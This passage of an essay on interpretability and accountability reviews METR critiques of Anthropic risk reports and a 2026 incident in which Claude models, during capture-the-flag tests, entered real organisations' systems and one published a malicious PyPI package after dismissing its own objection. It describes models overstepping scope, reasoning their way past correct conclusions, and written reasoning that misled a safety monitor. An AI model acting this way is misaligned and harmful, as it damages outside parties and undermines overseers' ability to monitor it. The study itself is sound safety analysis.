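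The report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and the audit of that model did use internal evidence, including the text tool. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which corresponds to the detection rate in the release example. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It recommended investigating test awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

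METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence that a developer does not have when deciding whether to release a model. The internal evidence had helped explain particular oddities and raise doubts about the behavioural tests, but METR's summary does not list any finding about activations among its reasons for agreeing.

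Another METR review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. That claim depended mainly on what the models could do, and evidence about a model's internals adds little on that point unless the model is hiding its abilities.

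By the time of a later report, Anthropic had more capable models. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this report was published in August but covered events only up to 15 July. METR reviewed its section on misalignment in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

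In all these cases, the limits of the models' abilities mattered more than findings about their internals. Those limits will provide less support for release as models improve, and the evidence from written reasoning may weaken too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed to understand networks completely, now concentrates on safety work that should pay off within 6 to 18 months. Another reason is the need to investigate cases such as the 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

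Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can still be useful, because other safeguards may catch what it misses. But a clean result from such a tool cannot yet be the main reason for releasing a model.

### How far to trust partial evidence

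Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of the field's aims a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress on a "proxy task", a test whose objective result would be real evidence of success. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

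Their experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from few features. Nanda and colleagues now think they learned little from this about whether autoencoders were useful. They had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. They also got poor results when they used autoencoders to make a model forget something. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

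Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, conclude more harshly that the returns from mechanistic interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". They note that DeepMind's autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They also cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task, but their account of those components held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

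They think the failures have a common cause. AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The size of the model is a strong objection to explaining all of it, but a release decision requires only an answer to a specific question and a reasonable estimate of how often the method gets it wrong. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a dangerous mechanism may stay inactive on nearly every input that auditors try. More than a year later, Cammarata estimated that most neurons in one language model have a single main job, which gives some reason for optimism about understanding individual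 parts. But thezvi, who welcomed the work, did not think it meant that researchers would soon solve interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some internal evidence. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, which can also be used to change a model's behaviour, without first working out what each part does. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 was such a pattern. Nanda (2025) discusses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* and notes that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. This success counts against the claim that looking inside models has brought no benefit, but it gives little support to the more ambitious project of working out what each part of a model does.

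Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, since one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues matched its accuracy with three short rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences. A judge or defendant can read those rules in full and dispute them.

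Rudin's argument is strong where a simple model performs as well as a complex one, which she thinks is common for data in tables. A court or lender in that position has little reason to accept an uncertain claim about a network's internals. But nobody has a set of readable rules that can write software or hold a conversation, so developers of language models cannot use a simple model instead. Readable models also do not guarantee good decisions. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct its worst mistakes.

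Without uncertain internal evidence, a developer often has to judge a language model by its behaviour alone, and that judgement can be wrong too. If Anthropic had ignored the activations of Sonnet 4.5, it would have seen only a misalignment rate of 0%. Partial evidence is most useful when a developer treats positive and negative findings differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other evidence has already lowered the risk to 0.6%, below the 1% threshold for release. The auditors then try a weak tool, with a detection rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A clean result would lower the risk only to 0.54%, and the developer would release the model as planned. An alarm would raise the risk to 1.8%, and the developer would hold the release until the auditors had investigated.

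A clean result from the same tool could not justify releasing a model that started at 2% risk, because it would barely lower that risk. The tool would still hold up about one harmless model in twenty. How serious those delays are depends mostly on how quickly the auditors can tell a false alarm from a real one.

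## Explaining an incident by what the model believed

Developers also make mechanism claims after an incident, when they have to explain why a model acted as it did. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

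Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, six days after identifying the incidents. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Its stated reason was that its instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation.

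### What the July account rested on

Anthropic's evidence for these beliefs was the models' chains of thought. In the most discussed incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. A model whose training data ended earlier might honestly find that date odd. But Mythos 5 had written down the right objection before dismissing it, so Anthropic had to judge whether the dismissal was sincere.

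The account fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic reported in July that, in four separate runs, the model entered the systems of a real company whose website shared a name with its fictional target. In all four, it eventually wrote that the system was real, and it carried on. In two of them, it had reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This is a belief about permission, which a model can hold while knowing that the system is real.

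### The exchange with Congress

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 other members of the House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic that the only published support for the July classification seemed to be the models' written reasoning (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They cited Anthropic's own study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that such reasoning often omits the factors driving a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had examined activations or rerun the incidents with changes and, if not, "what makes a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification".

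A chain of thought is text that the model generates, and the computation that selects an action can depend on things the text leaves out. The model may also write reasons that suit a choice it would have made anyway. The text does have some influence, because the model reads it back as input before the next step, so it is evidence about causes but not a full record of them. Training can make it less reliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that some of the company's training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which the company tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic did not say which models were affected.

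Anthropic also had earlier evidence against an innocent mistake. In the system card for Mythos 5, a safety document published before the incidents were public, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions in tests. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them.

Anthropic answered the members on 24 August with much the same explanation as in July. It wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It also wrote that Mythos 5 had seen that publishing the package would be an attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar (2026) replied on 2 September that he had asked Anthropic to rule out exactly this, a model reasoning its way past its own correct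 conclusion. He also complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without giving their results.

By then Anthropic had publicly changed its position. In its 31 August post, it named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, although it still thought the test's setup had contributed. On 9 September it published a full reassessment, in which it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed" and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

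The reassessment corrects the July report and does not mention the letter. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made the sentence about misconfiguration widely known by putting the letter on a list of Anthropic's failings and noting that the company had later walked it back. thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the list in October and agreed that the letter could have been handled better.

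### Making the real setting plainer

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed its surroundings were simulated, evidence that they were real should have changed its behavior. Anthropic's researchers tested this by resampling: they cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times from there. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, so nothing real was at risk.

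One of the cuts came just before the model committed to publishing the package. With the transcript unedited, the model wrote in about 11% of reruns that its target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, this rose to 88%. In both cases, the model went ahead with actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

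A more explicit edit did change the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

These two results rule out the simplest version of the July account, in which the model would have stopped once it saw that its target might be real. They are compatible with a model that stops only when it is certain, or with one that treats an explicit statement in its input almost as an order. The reruns are also limited, because each begins from a transcript in which the model has already pursued its goal for dozens of steps, and that history may keep it going.

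The researchers measured this last effect directly. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how recently the model had seen it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity undid much of the effect of an instruction it had just obeyed. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Momentum is an alternative to any explanation based on belief, because the model's view of whether its surroundings were real need not change from one row to the next.

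### Reading the same evidence twice

Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. The researchers showed the output of each action in the incident, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done so for 1% (three outputs). It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

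The difference between answering a question and volunteering a remark cannot explain a gap this large. Even excluding the silent 27%, the model called the evidence real in fewer than 2% of cases. But the original model had a prompt from Anthropic that placed it in a simulation, and the copies did not. A good simulation produces realistic output, so a reader who knows about the prompt should discount some of that realism. Anthropic did not report how often copies would judge the output of a genuine simulation to be real, which is the null control this comparison needs. If that rate were 70%, the 79% would mean little.

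The comparison for the third model, an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, is fairer because that model considered whether its surroundings were real. Over the stretch where it did so, separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model itself judged 31% that way. When the researchers replayed the stretch, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When asked afterwards whether it had weighed the evidence evenly, it reported at least some bias every time.

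The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's own safeguards, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact and flags dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When the researchers deleted the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's incident, however, the monitor caught the behaviour only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. It flagged nothing when given the actions alone. A developer that ignored chains of thought would therefore avoid the false excuses but also miss real warnings.

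### What the activations added

As the members of Congress had suggested, Anthropic examined activations, using two tools. One was the natural language autoencoder, the text tool from its pre-release audits. The other was the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text.

The template lens showed words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when Mythos 5 was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions) than in matched sentences (8.2%). The model referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 points in the run. At 44 of these (19%), the text descriptions indicated that something was real, although the model had not written anything like that nearby. Anthropic concluded that the model may have had doubts it did not write down, and called the evidence weakly suggestive.

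The evidence supports little more than that, because there is no figure from a run in a genuine simulation to compare with the 19%. A description such as "the network is real" might also reflect how the output looked rather than a doubt about the model's own conclusion.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model was rationalising when it answered questions about what it was doing. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4%. They point out that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

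The researchers did compare two groups of the research model's answers. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model promised not to touch real targets and then carried on with the task. It did not appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The researchers do not give the size of this second group. If it was as small as 15 answers, the same 5% rate would produce fewer than one signal on average, so finding none would not show that the groups differ.

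Anthropic's researchers still trust a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than any other method, because they have the most experience interpreting them. But the tests with edited transcripts did the most to overturn the July account, and they don't require anyone to know what the model was thinking.

### Where a stated belief did affect behaviour

The same kind of editing gave a different result for the other two models. For the research model, the researchers started from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, and counted how often it stopped again within ten actions. For Opus 4.7, they counted how often it went on to act against the real company's system.

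| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | Nothing | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | Stopped in 0% |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the setting was simulated | Stopped in 0% |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real | Stopped in 100% |
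| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Acted in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firmer prohibition in the user's turn | Acted in 0% |

What the research model wrote about its surroundings clearly affected what it did next. This is the best support for the idea behind the July account, that a model's stated view of its situation can govern its actions. However, the first row undermines one of the July report's reassurances. Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but in the reruns the model usually carried on.

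For Opus 4.7, permission mattered but whether the system was real did not, as its chain of thought had suggested. It said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had none. Because the model gave up the belief at the first follow-up question, it may have been closer to an assumption that the model had never examined. The notices in the table are prohibitions as well as information, so the model may have obeyed them without having held any earlier view on the matter.

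### Who was at fault, and what survives of the July account

An honest mistake about the facts usually reduces blame. If the models had sincerely and reasonably taken real systems for simulated ones, the fault lay with whoever left the connection open, and the remedy was to seal the tests and monitor them better. Anthropic accepted responsibility in July, writing that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This followed the tradition of "blameless" reviews, in which investigators look for faulty procedures instead of guilty people. But almost all the fixes it listed concerned the test environment.

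The reassessment adds a training decision that the July account gave nobody a reason to look for. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other had not, and it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

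Anthropic also built a simulated version of the flawed test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran several models on it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, two newer models did so in 31% and 33%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. The percentages are unreliable because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because this test really was a simulation, so models that called it one were correct. The differences between models are still informative, because all of them faced the same kind of flawed test and the flaw therefore cannot explain why some behaved so much worse than others.

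Parts of the July account hold up. Anthropic maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed. None of its prompts had told the models which systems were in scope. The strongest support comes from a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August in transcripts its July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness kept the session running. The model then entered an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos called the model in this case "fundamentally confused".

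The letter was also partly right to deny "misaligned goals". The reassessment found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to conceal anything and no coordination between models. But the letter was wrong to treat the absence of a hidden goal as a reason to attribute the incidents to the misconfiguration. A model that pursues only its assigned task can still be dangerous if it accepts almost any argument for continuing.

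### Whether "believed" was the right word

The claim that a model believed something is the strongest kind of claim about mechanism, and the July report supported it with the model's own statements. A belief should at least guide what the model does and stay fairly stable however someone asks about it. The views Mythos 5 expressed did poorly on both counts. Signs that the target was real changed what it wrote but had almost no effect on its actions.

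The model's answers to questions also shifted. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, over a thousand actions later, almost none did. The figure then jumped to about 40% after the model's record of the run was condensed to save space, although this gave the model no new information about the world. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

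People's beliefs waver too, and a defender of the July wording could argue that Mythos 5 thought a simulation likely without being sure. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when the researchers asked why it was proceeding. Even if those figures reflect what it believed, a security tester who thought there was a one-in-twenty chance of attacking a stranger would have to stop and check. On this reading, the model did believe something close to what Anthropic attributed to it in July, but its conduct was still reckless.

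The replacement explanation, "biased reasoning", needs the same scrutiny because it is also a claim about what drives the model. Anthropic defines it as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favour justifying one's actions. One possible cause is a wish to finish the task. The prompt may also have anchored the model's reading of everything that followed, and Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which could teach a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Two findings support the wish to finish. When the research model could abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every rerun that started shortly after its target had disappeared. And a version of Mythos 5 that had more practice in accepting failure scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

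A more informative test would show Mythos 5 its own transcript up to the decisive point, tell it that the task was over, and ask whether the systems it had reached were real. If it said they were, its wish to continue would be the likelier reason it had earlier treated them as simulated. If it still called them simulated, the likelier reason would be the prompt or its training. Outsiders can use the redacted transcript Anthropic published to check how the company categorised the model's reasoning, but they would need access to the model to run this test.

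## Who bears the cost of a wrong claim, and who should correct it

Only Anthropic can run a further test on Mythos 5, but the incident that the test would help explain also harmed outside organisations. This split is common. People who make a claim about a model's internal mechanism benefit as soon as others believe it, while the harm from a mistake comes later and often falls on someone else.

Researchers gain publications and standing from claims to understand AI systems. A laboratory can cite a reassuring finding when it releases a model, and a company that sells a credit-scoring or diagnostic system can show one to its customers. Interpretability companies such as Goodfire have a commercial interest in people believing that networks can be read. Investors can gain too, as when Andreessen Horowitz told lawmakers, in an argument for open-source AI, that the black-box problem was solved.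 Lan and colleagues want audits of interpretability research, and most of them work at a company called Martian, so people who propose better checking can also have a stake. These interests are a reason to ask who else has checked a claim, though they don't make it false.

The losers differ according to the kind of mistake:

| Who | Cost of false reassurance | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
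| People subject to a system's decisions | Harm, with no reason to suspect it | Loss of a service that would have worked for them |
| Outside firms and users | Damage from a system that someone called safe | Delay or withdrawal of a product they rely on |
| Other researchers | Work built on a mechanism that is not there, or a danger that nobody looks for any more | Months spent on a danger that does not exist |
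| The developer or vendor | Little, unless the harm comes to light and someone traces it back | An immediate loss of sales or reputation |

The party most hurt by a false alarm can usually contest it. If an auditor wrongly reports that a scoring model uses applicants' nationality, the vendor has the money, the motive and the access to the model it needs to show the mistake. False reassurance is seldom challenged this way, because the people it harms may never learn that anyone made a claim, and the developer has little reason to look for the error. Reassuring mistakes are therefore likely to last longer, which is a reason to check reassuring claims more carefully. However, a small open-source project may be unable to answer a false alarm, and an alarming finding may get more attention than its refutation.

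Wrong claims about feelings or awareness may also harm the system itself. Some people argue for precaution because, if a model can suffer and its developer wrongly concludes that it cannot, the harm could recur in every copy in use, and there might be nobody to complain on its behalf. Others think the opposite mistake is more likely and more harmful. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot has feelings may stay in a harmful attachment to it, follow its advice out of sympathy, or give it care that a person or an animal needs, and a company could exploit that belief to keep customers. Evidence about internals, including the emotion directions in Claude, cannot yet settle whether a model has feelings. Until there is a better test, a developer that announces either answer as a finding puts somebody at risk without enough evidence to justify it.

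### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to put claims about what happens inside an AI system into legal documents. It places duties on the provider of a high-risk system (the company that markets it under its own name) and on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). A bank that licenses a credit-scoring system is a deployer. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association.

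Providers must write technical documentation with the contents listed in *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online. Point 2(b) requires a description of the system's "general logic", its main design choices and the goal it is designed to optimise. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical help deployers need to interpret the outputs, and point 2(g) requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Mahale, who read the amended Act in August 2026, quotes the same wording for the general logic and the interpretation of outputs.

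Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence. But Annex IV does not mention circuits, features or activations, and it lists "general logic" among the design specifications. A provider could therefore reasonably describe only what its developers chose, such as the training data and the objective, and not the procedure the network learned. A provider that files a circuit claims more than the text clearly requires, and has to be able to support that claim.

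*Article 14*, in the Commission's edition, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A claim about how the system works inside, meant to help them interpret its output, could make that bias worse. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct its worst predictions.

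*Article 86*, in the same edition, lets affected people demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, takes precedence wherever it already gives a right to an explanation, according to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC.

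The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved several of the AI Act's dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The requirements for documentation and oversight will apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. A system on the market by its deadline can stay there without meeting the requirements until its provider significantly changes the design.

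It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the article, so the right appears to exist already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A refused applicant therefore cannot safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Once the documentation duty applies, few outsiders will read a credit-scoring system's documentation before the system goes on sale. According to the amending regulation, outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems among the uses in Annex III. Smaller firms may also use a simplified form, which the amendment extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. National authorities can examine the documentation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*,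 published around the time of the amendment, reports that several member states had not yet appointed theirs.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank uses a vendor's scoring network and lends to anyone who scores at least 600. She scores 570. The vendor claims in its documentation that one component of the network tracks applicants' debts relative to their income and lowers their scores accordingly, so the bank's letter gives her debts relative to her income as the reason. The vendor had patched this component on past applications, and the scores had moved as expected. But the component responds to the number of recent addresses, and in those applications people with heavy debts had also moved house often.

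She spends €2,000 of her savings to clear a credit card, waits six months and reapplies. She now scores 574, and the bank refuses her again. Her file contains an address where she never lived, and without it her first application would have scored 612. She could have asked for a correction, but the letter gave her no reason to check that part of the file. If most people in her city who move often are recent immigrants, she might also have had grounds for a discrimination complaint. She does not make one because a debt-to-income ratio sounds like a lawful reason.

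The bank has lost a good customer without noticing, and the vendor has lost nothing. An open refusal to explain would have served her better, because it would have given her something to complain about. BEUC argues that an explanation has to enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and decide what to do about it. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline when they decline to explain. Neither measure would have helped here, because the bank did explain. Lan and colleagues report that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejects generic reasons for refusing credit and expects lenders that use data on spending behaviour to name the behaviour responsible. Requiring that detail would not have helped her either, because the letter was already specific and the reason it gave was wrong.

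Dun & Bradstreet Austria used an algorithm that rated an Austrian woman as financially unreliable when she sought a small amount of credit for a phone contract. The company refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets as one reason. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, this duty covers any difference between the actual result and the one the customer was told. The Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed step-by-step description is not enough, so an accurate circuit diagram would probably not be enough either.

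The Court suggested an alternative that requires no claim about what happens inside the system. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it could be appropriate to tell a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The bank could have rescored the loan applicant's file twice, once without the credit card debt and once without the disputed address. She would have seen from the scores of 574 and 612 which entry mattered, whatever the component inside the network does.

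This kind of explanation has limits. Several changes might reverse a refusal, and the bank chooses which to report. Changing one entry alone can also produce a combination of entries that was not in the network's training data. The result for one applicant does not show whether the network treats a whole group unfairly. But for a single refused loan, this explanation is easier to check than any account of the network's internals.

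### Who owed her a correct account

The vendor may have taken its method from a research paper in which the researchers warned that components found this way can track something else. On one view, that warning fulfilled their duty. They reported what they found and how far to trust it, much as Jeffrey thought scientists should, and they cannot police every later use. If they were blamed when strangers misused their work, they might publish fewer of the tentative results that others need.

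The opposing view is that researchers can usually predict which part of a paper people will repeat. Far more people see Azaria and Mitchell's title, for example, than see the quotation marks they put around "know" in their text. Warnings also take little effort to write and easily become boilerplate.

A warning seems to be enough when it appears beside the claim and describes how the claim could fail. The vendor would have known what to test if the warning had been "We did not separate debt from address history" rather than "further work is needed". But even a good warning covers only what the researchers knew when they wrote it. If they later find that their method confuses related inputs, they may be the only people who know, and a public note would take them little effort.

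The law does not require that note. The Act excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the Act, responsibility starts with the company that puts the system on the market, and it covers anything the company has copied from a paper into its documentation.

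The vendor also has a heavier moral duty, because neither the bank nor the applicant can patch a component. A company that makes a claim only it can check should run the tests an informed critic would run, and publish the results even if unwelcome. Companies can object that this delays disclosure, and speed was Anthropic's reason for publishing the account of the July incidents that it later revised. But Anthropic could have reported what the models did at once and waited for the experiments before explaining why.

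Secrecy is a better objection, since outsiders with a copy of a network could misuse or leak it, but the objection still needs to be justified in each case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not sufficiently explained why it could not provide the information.

Under the amended Act, when one firm takes over another's system and becomes its legal provider, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It also does not extend to the people the system judges.

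A regulator that accepts a filing makes it more credible, so it should check the filing first. Mahale found that the most common statement about a circuit came from only 41% of defensible analyses, and argues that a claim without such a figure has been asserted but not audited. The figure would not have exposed the vendor's mistake if every analysis had used the same past applications, because they would all have confused debts with addresses and agreed. The regulator should also ask for results on cases where a rival explanation predicts something different, such as applicants with small debts and many addresses.

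An authority need not verify every mechanism claim it receives, but it should give no weight to one that the provider has not tested against a rival explanation, and it should not let a deployer give such a claim to an applicant as the reason for a refusal. This rule would answer two objections to stricter demands, that authorities lack the staff to enforce them and that they may drive providers towards statements too vague to be wrong.

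### Remedies and objections to them

Lan and colleagues illustrate a full audit with an imagined study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study claims to have found the components that recognise urgent cases. The auditors obtain the exact model, code and data, check that the altered prompts are realistic, and rerun the main experiments on new examples. They find effects of about the same size as the study reported.

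The auditors then look at the study's measure of success, the probability that the model gives to the label "urgent". Suppose that patching a component raises this from 20% to 35%, but also raises "not urgent" from 20% to 35% by making all other words less likely. The two labels are still equally likely, yet the component scores as important. When the auditors use the difference between the two logits instead, several components have a negligible or negative effect. They conclude that nobody should use the finding in clinical decisions until the researchers repeat the study with a better measure.

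The rerun had succeeded, so a replication alone would have supported the mistaken claim. This matters for groups such as Second Look Research, which aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. Replications can expose coding errors and lucky samples, but not a measure that gives the same wrong answer every time. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for repeating a study exactly and "reproduction" for repeating it under changed conditions. Reproduction is the better test of a claim about a mechanism, if the changes include the measure.

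Lan and colleagues' main proposal is continuous reviewing. Peer review usually happens once, before publication, while much of the later criticism appears in forum posts, chat servers and social media threads that are hard to find and easy to lose. For example, a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original gap between the names, but this result appeared in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can attach such results to a study at any time, receive credit for them, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines that can be revised.

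They also propose source tracking, which links each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. If someone refutes an assumption, everyone following a claim that depends on it receives a warning. This could have helped the loan applicant, because a vendor following the research paper would have learned that the paper's method confuses related inputs. But many claims are only partly wrong. In the dispute over card shuffles, both conflicting explanations were partly right, so a warning that either was false would have misled readers. Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilities that change with the evidence and leaving the final judgement to people, but a precise-looking number could still hide a dispute about what the evidence means.

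Critics could say that the field is too young for standards, or that standards would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and that passing them should count as one piece of evidence, not proof. Others may ask why anyone should verify an explanation if a method based on it works in practice. The reply is that somebody has to define "works", and a benchmark may leave out the unusual cases that matter in a hospital. Lan and colleagues admit that the platform has no users yet and that full verification may be too expensive for the largest models.

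Reviewers on an open platform also cannot test a closed model, so developers would have to give outside evaluators access. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the value of an outsider who can see unpublished material. But a reviewer who sees only documents cannot run a null control, which requires the model's parameters or at least its activations. Developers can reasonably worry about leaks, while evaluators worry that a company granting access voluntarily can choose whom to admit and what they may publish. A legal right to test a system, like the one the Act now gives to firms that take over a system, would make evaluators less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

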